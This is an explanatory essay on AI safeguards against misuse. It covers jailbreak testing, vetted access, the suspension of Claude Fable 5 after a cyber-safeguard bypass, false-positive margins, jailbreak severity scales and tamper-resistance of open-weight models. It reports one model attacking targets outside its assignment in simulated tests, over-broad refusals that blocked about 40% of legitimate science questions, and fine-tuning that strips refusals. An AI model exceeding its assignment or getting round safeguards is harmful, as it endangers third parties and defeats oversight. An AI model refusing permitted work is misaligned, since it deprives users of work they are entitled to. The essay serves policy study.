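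The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, which suggests that xAI had improved the safeguards there. However, the automatic graders missed about a third of successful biological jailbreaks in a check against human judgment. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% and not count as universal. The misses weren't spread that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did count, but some universal jailbreaks for biology may have gone uncounted.

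The ranking also doesn't measure false positives, so a model that refused every request would share first place. It doesn't cover sexual deepfakes either, so Grok's position doesn't show whether X's restrictions on undressing women in images still work.

### How long current safeguards last

The AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. Davies described an increase of about the same size, from ten minutes to seven hours. His team still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

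In Davies's data, a model's capability explained less than 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks, so newer models don't become harder to jailbreak just because they are more capable. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money a company puts into its defenses. This supports holding companies to the standard of the best protected models, because weak safeguards largely result from the company's own choices.

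In 2026, Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The seven-hour figure came from a different model, and perhaps a different kind of request, so the two figures don't establish a trend, but they suggest that 40-fold improvements every six months are unlikely to continue.

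The institute also seems to have jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI's attacks failed to do. A secondhand Russian report, МирТесен's *Британский институт безопасности выявил серьёзные уязвимости в модели OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, says the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in the model. If so, the model passed a broad test with known methods but failed against experts who concentrated on it. Someone planning a catastrophic attack could use either approach, so a company that wants to release a dangerous capability needs evidence from both kinds of test.

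### Restricting a capability to vetted users

When the evidence falls short, a developer can offer the model to everyone but reserve its most dangerous functions for people it has vetted. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it named on September 1, 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company said it planned to widen access through a program called Daybreak.

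The restriction works mainly by reducing the number of attempts. Suppose 1 in 100,000 users would try to attack a power grid. That would be 1,000 people among 100 million users, but almost certainly nobody among 500 vetted security experts. The experts can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in software before an attacker finds them. But many honest users lose a useful tool.

Even with vetting, an outsider might steal an expert's account. If the public version is the same model behind stronger filters, as seems likely, a jailbreak could also give anyone some of the restricted functions. OpenAI would then still be relying on the safeguards whose adequacy was in doubt.

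The unlocked model can also cause trouble for honest users. The UK institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Checking who the user is doesn't prevent this, because the user didn't intend any misuse.

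This solution does little to prevent sexual deepfakes, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need to undress strangers in photographs, whereas security experts do need a model that can attack software. X at first limited Grok's image functions to paying users, but paying doesn't show that a user has good intentions. The provider of an image editor should block such edits for everyone, with narrow exceptions for testers and for adults who have reliably proved their consent.

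### Harm reduction under another name?

A critic could say that all these standards are harm reduction, because developers accept that some attackers will succeed, measure how much the safeguards slow them down, and release the model when the delay seems large enough. In the worked example, a company could make a safety case for releasing an assistant that it expected to add 12.5 deaths a year.

Defenders would reply that the company has to meet a limit on absolute risk, whatever percentage of the risk its safeguards remove. If there were 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the same safeguards would still remove 88% of the added risk, but 125 expected deaths a year would remain, so the company could not release the assistant.

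The reply is correct about the method Clymer and colleagues describe. It is much less convincing about the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which give no figure for acceptable risk, so the companies' leaders can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards. These frameworks are a form of harm reduction in which the companies also promise to take large risks seriously.

Even a numerical limit covers only the harm one model adds. If ten companies each stay just below a limit of 20 deaths a year, together they could add almost 200. A company could also make its contribution look smaller by counting its rivals' models among the tools attackers already have. Each could then argue that its weak safeguards hardly matter because the others' are weak too. Regulators can prevent this by specifying which tools count as already available. California does something similar in its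 exemption for information available elsewhere, which doesn't count other general-purpose AI models as a source.

The limit also applies after release. If continued testing shows that a model exceeds it, the company has to restrict or withdraw a product that people are already paying for.

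## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: a strict standard and its costs

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it. The US government had learned of one way around the model's safeguards and responded with an export-control order. The order came close to requiring zero failures, although the government never published the standard it was applying.

### Release, report and withdrawal

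On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public, along with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, Anthropic offered it only to trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers discover them.

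Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way around its cyber safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already concerned about AI-assisted attacks on the financial system.

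The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, and early that evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

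On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

### Which standard did the government apply?

Officials explained their decision mostly in interviews and on social media. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that officials told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of begging, and that they saw Amazon's findings as "proof" of a national security problem. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export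 controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed Anthropic's reaction to the concerns.

A source close to Anthropic disputes parts of this. The source told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government had known about the planned release and hadn't objected, and that officials gave no details of the threat when they set the deadline. Most of these accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so it's hard to say how much chance Anthropic had to fix the problem first.

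Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Taken literally, that is a zero-failure requirement, which many security experts say no company knows how to meet. But Sacks also wrote that the issue "should be easily resolved", which makes sense only if he meant repairing the bypass that Amazon had found. A developer can repair every known bypass, but it can't promise that no unknown ones remain.

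The outcome fits the weaker requirement better. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls even though that figure was below 100% and covered only one technique.

Officials also didn't apply the standard to every model. One told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the danger of bypassing a model's safeguards depends on what the model can do, as well as on what the first testers got from it. That worry is reasonable, because the next person to use the method might ask for something much worse than Amazon's researchers did.

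The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and it had added about 50 organizations to the list of those with access to Mythos after the government approved an earlier version. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Even so, it's unclear from this case whether the administration would have suspended a model over one bypass if it had trusted the company.

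### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak". The company said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which publicly available models could find without any bypass. Testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had never promised perfect resistance. It relied on defense in depth and kept customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate attacks.

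After two weeks of review, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these findings are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no added capability.

Outsiders can check only some of this.

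| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got around a safeguard | Anthropic, officials and people familiar with Amazon |
| The results were ordinary defensive work | Anthropic, and one outside expert to whom it showed Amazon's report |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic's own tests |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone |
| US government testers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic's description of their view |

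The outside expert, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Her opinion carries weight because she read the report. Techzine also called the response outsized in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

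Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, while its later account also mentioned the exploit code. This counts somewhat against the company, which has since written that Fable 5's safeguards should block the automatic generation of exploits. The company's tests suggest the code may have been too simple to matter, but a safeguard seems to have missed something closer to what it was meant to block than the first statement implied.

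### Would such a standard halt every release?

Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, this "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Independent tests in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, support this. The tracker estimates how likely a single jailbreak attempt is to get past a model's safeguards. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, listed in November 2026, the estimate is 5.7% for requests for help with chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did better, at 1.4% for chemical weapons, but would still not meet a standard that allows no failures.

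In practice, releases continued, because the government did not apply such a requirement to the whole industry. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July after a government-required preview, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article calls for a predictable process in which companies know in advance what standard they must meet. It also discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

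Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order itself was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress never designed export-control powers for models that people use through an online service. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, also criticized the order, saying criminals don't care about export rules. He had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware, and saw this as a reason to improve computer security instead of policing models. But it could equally be a reason to require better safeguards on the weaker model.

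The order is easier to defend as a pause than as a lasting standard. On 12 June, officials knew of a weakness in the safeguards of a very capable model but didn't know how far it extended. Suspending the model gave them time to find out, which fits Sunstein's argument for accepting losses to keep an option open. The losses were large, however. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Glasswing's members also lost access for two weeks to Mythos 5, which they had been using to repair the kind of software flaws that worried the government.

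### The safety margin

A classifier can't perfectly separate a security engineer's request from a criminal's, because the two may use the same words. A developer therefore has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this range of requests the safety margin. A wider margin makes a disguised attack less likely to pass as ordinary work. A minor jailbreak may also get answers only to requests within the margin, and those answers do little harm.

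Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply. Fable 5 should block all of these requests.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits, which professionals also do when they test a client's defenses. Fable 5 should block these until Anthropic can better verify who is asking.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
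- **Benign use**, such as debugging. Any block here is a false positive.

Fable 5 already had a wider margin at launch than any earlier Anthropic model. The classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon's report then blocked even more harmless coding and debugging requests. An older model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead, so the usual harm to the user is a worse answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about excessive blocking even before the suspension.

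Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a margin that blocked nearly all biology questions, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, gives an independent measure of how often the safeguards blocked legitimate questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have blocked roughly 40% of the questions.

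In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a more precise classifier that cut biology blocks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic thus later judged most of the original blocks unnecessary, but at launch it had no classifier that could identify them. The company said waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use it for much of their work. Through a separate verification program, Anthropic gives life scientists more permissive safeguards on some of its models.

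### Why most blocked requests are harmless

As the earlier example of 499 false positives in every 500 refusals showed, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests when misuse is rare. Let b be the share of requests that are malicious, t the share of malicious requests it blocks and f the share of legitimate requests it blocks. The malicious share of all blocked requests is then

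$$\frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

Suppose users make a million cyber requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. A classifier that blocks 99% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones would block 99 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones, so only about 1 in 200 blocked requests would be malicious.

The table shows what happens if the developer uses a narrower or wider margin. All the rates are invented because Anthropic has not published the equivalent figures for its new classifier.

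| Margin | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests stopped per day | Legitimate requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 0.2% | 90 | 2,000 |
| Wide | 99% | 2% | 99 | 20,000 |
| Very wide | 99.9% | 20% | 99.9 | 200,000 |

Moving from the narrow margin to the wide one stops nine more malicious requests and blocks 18,000 more legitimate ones, or 2,000 for each extra malicious request. The next step blocks 200,000 legitimate requests for each extra malicious one it stops. A developer that insisted on stopping every malicious request would block nearly every request.

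How wide a margin the developer should use depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose each false positive costs a user $1 in lost time, and 1 in 10,000 malicious requests would lead to $1 billion in damage. Stopping one malicious request is then worth $100,000 on average. The wide margin costs $2,000 per extra malicious request stopped, so it is easily worthwhile. The very wide margin costs $200,000, which fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. A regulator using the British idea of gross disproportion might still require it, because the cost is only twice the benefit. If the damage were $10 billion, the very wide margin would pass the ordinary test.

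The result is very different for sexual deepfakes when misuse is common. Suppose 5% of the million daily requests to an image editor seek to undress a real person. With the same 99% and 2% rates, the classifier blocks 49,500 abusive requests and 19,000 legitimate ones, so 72% of blocked requests are abusive. A strict filter also does little harm to the editor's legitimate users, who lose a holiday picture when it wrongly blocks them, whereas a virologist might lose a day's work on a vaccine.

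FAR.AI's ranking leaves out false positives, but *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced an index that scores models on both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Mitchell (2026) covered in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

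Anthropic calculates the level by adding scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

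If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in software that millions of people use, but they can't lower it. This rule keeps a company from lowering an inconvenient score later, but a company that scores its own model can still argue at the start that the capability gain is zero.

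Under the scale, a jailbreak is tolerable if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding is right, that finding would also rate at or near CJS-0, so Anthropic has proposed a scale that assigns little or no severity to the reason its own model was suspended. Techzine accused Anthropic of trying to write the rules for the whole industry.

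Another problem with a moving baseline is that severity falls whenever a rival releases a dangerous model. In September, the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. If GLM-5.3 counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks similar abilities now gets a lower score than it would have in July, although it is just as useful to an attacker who has only Fable 5. California's law avoids this problem because it does not take rival models into account.

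AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk areas. Anthropic's scale partly accounts for this by letting reviewers raise the score of a narrow jailbreak, but it doesn't require them to.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but reports no confirmation that one was based on the other. The forum's framework also uses four axes, each scored from zero to three, and gives capability gain even more influence by letting it limit how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. The forum adds that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless or that companies may ignore it. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises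 against relying on the framework before then.

### The same tolerance for nudification tools?

The government forced Fable 5 off the market over a bypass with no known victims. When Grok was producing thousands of sexualized images an hour, X kept it available and restricted the feature over about two weeks. ISD still found scores of nudification sites in April. Anyone counting only the harm already done would have expected Grok to face the stricter response.

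The possible size of a cyberattack can justify treating Fable 5 more strictly, but only if the bypass made such an attack more likely. If weaker models offered the same help, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little of the risk from the bypass. Officials could still fear that the bypass would unlock further help, which would justify a short pause while they checked.

Anthropic's point about weaker models is also a version of the argument that restricting one model does little when others offer the same capability. The surge of abuse on Grok undermined that argument for sexual deepfakes. The argument is stronger for skilled cyberattackers, because a criminal who can exploit a software flaw is more likely than a teenager with a classmate's photograph to switch to another model when one refuses.

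For the same reason, a regulator couldn't adapt the severity scale to sexual deepfakes just by replacing the examples. Nudification tools are so common that a jailbreak of an image generator would usually offer no capability gain, so it would score zero no matter how many women its users humiliated. The European Union's test of reasonable and adequate safeguards suits sexual deepfakes better, because it applies even if other tools could produce the same picture. Anthropic would probably have passed that test, since its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry and it blocked the reported technique within three weeks.

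## Open-weight models: safeguards that users can remove and developers cannot repair

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 within hours of the government's order because customers had only ever used the model through a service. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order could at most have stopped some further downloads. People who already had the model could have kept using it, with or without its safeguards, and passed copies to others.

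### What a developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier one. Later that year OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and its downloads from Hugging Face grew to over three million a month. If testers found a similar flaw in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it. OpenAI also couldn't monitor how people use their copies or make them keep its filters on.

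Someone who removes an open-weight model's safeguards can also share the altered model with everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and each has a 1% chance of defeating its safeguards alone. If the model is hosted and nobody shares methods, about ten of them succeed. If the model has open weights, only one person needs to succeed, because that person can upload an altered copy for the other 999. The chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. The average person's skill then hardly matters, because everyone can rely on the most skilled person who is willing to share.

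People share jailbreaks for hosted models too, but the provider can block them once it learns of them. The safeguards in a downloaded model stay as they were at release, while the methods for removing them improve. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Some users weaken safeguards without meaning to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, cites research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

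### Removing knowledge before training

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to build its safeguards into the weights. Refusal training is a weak safeguard because further training can reverse it. Some researchers have tried "unlearning", which is extra training meant to make a finished model lose a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. A likely explanation is that unlearning mostly hides the knowledge without removing it.

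In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned about dangerous biology would be harder to modify for misuse. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and for some of them they first removed documents related to dangerous biology. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which came to about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A weaker filter also used a small classifier, late in training, to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

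O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. A model that always picked the longest of the four options would score 46% on the public version of this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

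The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, over some 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the model's parameters. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the best of the other methods.

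Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge along with the question. They wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. A method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects helped, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

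O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model, so the model may add little. A novice, however, may still need help choosing and understanding papers. Human experts search the scientific literature better than novices do, and a model that knows the subject might likewise search better than one that does not. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

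How well filtering works also depends on how thorough it is. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous biology text and cut several other biology datasets by about half. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability for which the company had made no such cut, so halving those datasets seems to have achieved little. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything they could find on the subject, which may explain why their filtering achieved more. But their models were small and far from the most capable of their size, and it is unclear how much filtering a larger model would need.

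### Making an image model hard to retrain

Filtering is less durable in image models. Kamachee and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can always teach a filtered model to make sexual images, citing *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Cretu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in only a small share of the training documents. Knowledge of what a naked body looks like doesn't fit that description. Making abusive images also takes nearly the same abilities as making lawful images of consenting adults, so a developer can't remove one set of abilities and keep the other.

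Developers can instead train the model to resist retraining. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) alternate between training that damages the model's internal representation of an unwanted subject, partly by pushing it toward random noise, and training that preserves the model's ability to make harmless pictures.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using subjects that included Van Gogh's painting style. After an older method that only erased the style, the model relearned it within 100 steps of fine-tuning. With GIFT, the model produced nothing in the style until about step 600. After that, it made near copies of the paintings in the fine-tuning set but could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. If the same were true of sexual images, a retrained model might reproduce the pictures it was retrained on but still be poor at depicting a new victim.

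Another method, IMMA, blocked the style more completely but also made the model's harmless pictures worse, which a company that wants people to use its model is unlikely to accept. GIFT does less damage, and Kamachee and colleagues report that it withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while the model could still learn from harmless images.

| Safeguard | How long it held | Source |
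|---|---|---|
| Unlearning in several studies | Fewer than 100 examples | Bengio and colleagues |
| Best methods when outsiders attack them | Several hundred steps | Casper and colleagues |
| GIFT, against an art style | About 600 steps | Abdalla and colleagues |
| GIFT, against sexual images | Up to 2,500 steps | Kamachee and colleagues |
| Filtering of biology text | At least 10,000 steps | O'Brien and colleagues |

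These figures are not directly comparable, because a step can involve more or fewer examples and the models differ greatly. It also matters who did the testing. Casper and colleagues observed in March 2026 that researchers who propose a defense often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while outside teams have broken even the best methods within several hundred steps. The figures for GIFT and *Deep Ignorance* come from the researchers who developed the methods, so they are best read as what a defense can do before a determined outsider has tried to defeat it. Casper helped lead *Deep Ignorance*, which makes his caution more credible.

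### Who is stopped by 10,000 steps?

The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors, which would cost about $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. They concede that someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for very little extra money.

Good training data may be the greater obstacle. The study's biology documents and questions came from a project that cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting suitable data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than the harmless material they used in its place. A group with such experts might not need the model much. But nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need, and one group could share its data with others.

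Data is no obstacle for sexual images, which are plentiful online. GIFT's inventors needed only 40 to run their test.

A 15-year-old who wants a sexual deepfake of a classmate won't retrain a model himself, whether that takes 100 training steps or 10,000. He relies on people who adapt models and build apps, so resistance to fine-tuning protects the classmate only if it discourages those people. It could discourage hobbyists: if 50 would publish an adapted model when the work takes an hour, but only two when it takes a week, distribution platforms would have far fewer models to find and remove. A nudification business won't be deterred, because at $1 a picture its first 100 sales would cover $100 of computing.

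Unprotected models also limit the benefit. When Stability AI filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0, many users stayed with the older version. People will have a reason to attack a resistant model once it makes much better pictures than the unprotected ones, so the strongest attacks may come after the defense becomes common.

A funded group planning a biological attack faces fewer obstacles. It can afford the computing power and perhaps the experts, it doesn't have to share its altered model on a platform where it might be detected, and a delay of a few days makes no difference to a project that takes a year. Filtering could still hinder such a group if the missing knowledge is hard to obtain. But a developer would be relying on a guess about the group's budget and contacts, and could not strengthen the safeguard if the guess proved wrong.

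### Testing the model as if the safeguards were gone

Testers can evaluate an open-weight model's protection against misuse either by measuring how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards or by assuming that someone will remove them and assessing how dangerous the model would then be.

The second approach sets a demanding standard. Take the earlier example of 100 people a year who each have a 1 in 100 chance of completing an attack once a model helps them. A hosted model could stay within the limit of one attack in 10,000 years by letting through only 1 attempt in 10,000. Without safeguards, every attempt gets through, and the expected number of attacks per year is

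$$100 \times 1 \times \frac{1}{100} = 1$$

The model itself would meet the same limit only if it raised each person's chance of success by no more than 1 in a million. No laboratory trial could detect so small an effect, so evaluators instead compare the unprotected model's abilities with a capability threshold or with models they already consider safe enough.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it for misuse, as an adversary might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Rewarding the model for complying brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. The researchers trained it further in biology, with a web browser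 and data from experts, and trained another version on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

The biology training partly worked. After it, the model outperformed human experts on long written questions about biological threats, but it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3.

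The hacking training barely improved the model's performance. The model already answered nearly all hacking requests, and its failures came mainly from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of the exercises in simulated computer networks.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

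This is much better evidence than how often the unmodified model refuses. But the conclusion depends on how much risk OpenAI considered acceptable. One of its benchmarks for acceptable risk was o3, which had already outperformed most virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had begun treating another of its products as High in biology only weeks earlier. Someone who considered o3 too dangerous could read the same results as a reason to withhold gpt-oss.

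The test also gives only a lower bound on what an adversary could achieve. Wallace and colleagues list several changes that might have made the model more dangerous, including more varied data, better software tools and further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers also have more time than the testers had, since someone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can retrain it years later with better methods. A developer therefore needs a wide margin between its test result and its threshold.

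A worst-case test is less useful for sexual deepfakes, because almost any capable image model would fail it. If failing meant a developer could not release the model, few open-weight image models would be left. Measuring the effort needed to produce the first abusive picture is more informative. That effort may also matter under the EU ban, which depends on whether a system produces the prohibited material without significant technical modification. A model that needs thousands of steps of retraining to do so would probably not meet that condition.

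### What developers have reported

Few developers publish either kind of test. Kamachee and colleagues examined the documentation for ten popular open-weight video models and found no reports of testing for sexual content after fine-tuning, and no mention of safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. Cosmos's developer had tested the unmodified model for sexual content and child sexual abuse material. CogVideoX's developers said by email that they had done some testing, but gave no details.

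Language models are only slightly better documented. Casper and colleagues looked at the ten developers whose 2025 models had been downloaded most by October of that year. Six said something about removing harmful training data, only OpenAI reported testing its own model by tampering with it, and none described training a model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may do more than they disclose. They also think private developers have little incentive to invest in such safeguards, because the work is expensive and the result will always be imperfect.

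The survey leaves out the models of 2026, which are more capable. Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3 suggest that open-weight models have become more dangerous without becoming much better protected. However, Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### Marginal risk

Defenders of open weights argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, or how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This was one of two questions OpenAI asked about gpt-oss, and it found that on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues had not given the other models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

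The argument is sound for any one release. Someone who can already download an equally capable model gains little from a second one, so withholding the second one loses its benefits and prevents almost no misuse. As with hosted models, the argument is stronger for skilled attackers than for casual makers of sexual deepfakes.

Judging each release only by the risk it adds works badly over a long series of releases. Suppose the best existing open-weight model creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each new release raises that chance by a tenth of its current level. Each increase is small, but the yearly chance passes 0.5% with the 17th release and 1% with the 25th. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. A developer could ask both whether its release adds much risk and whether the total would still be tolerable.

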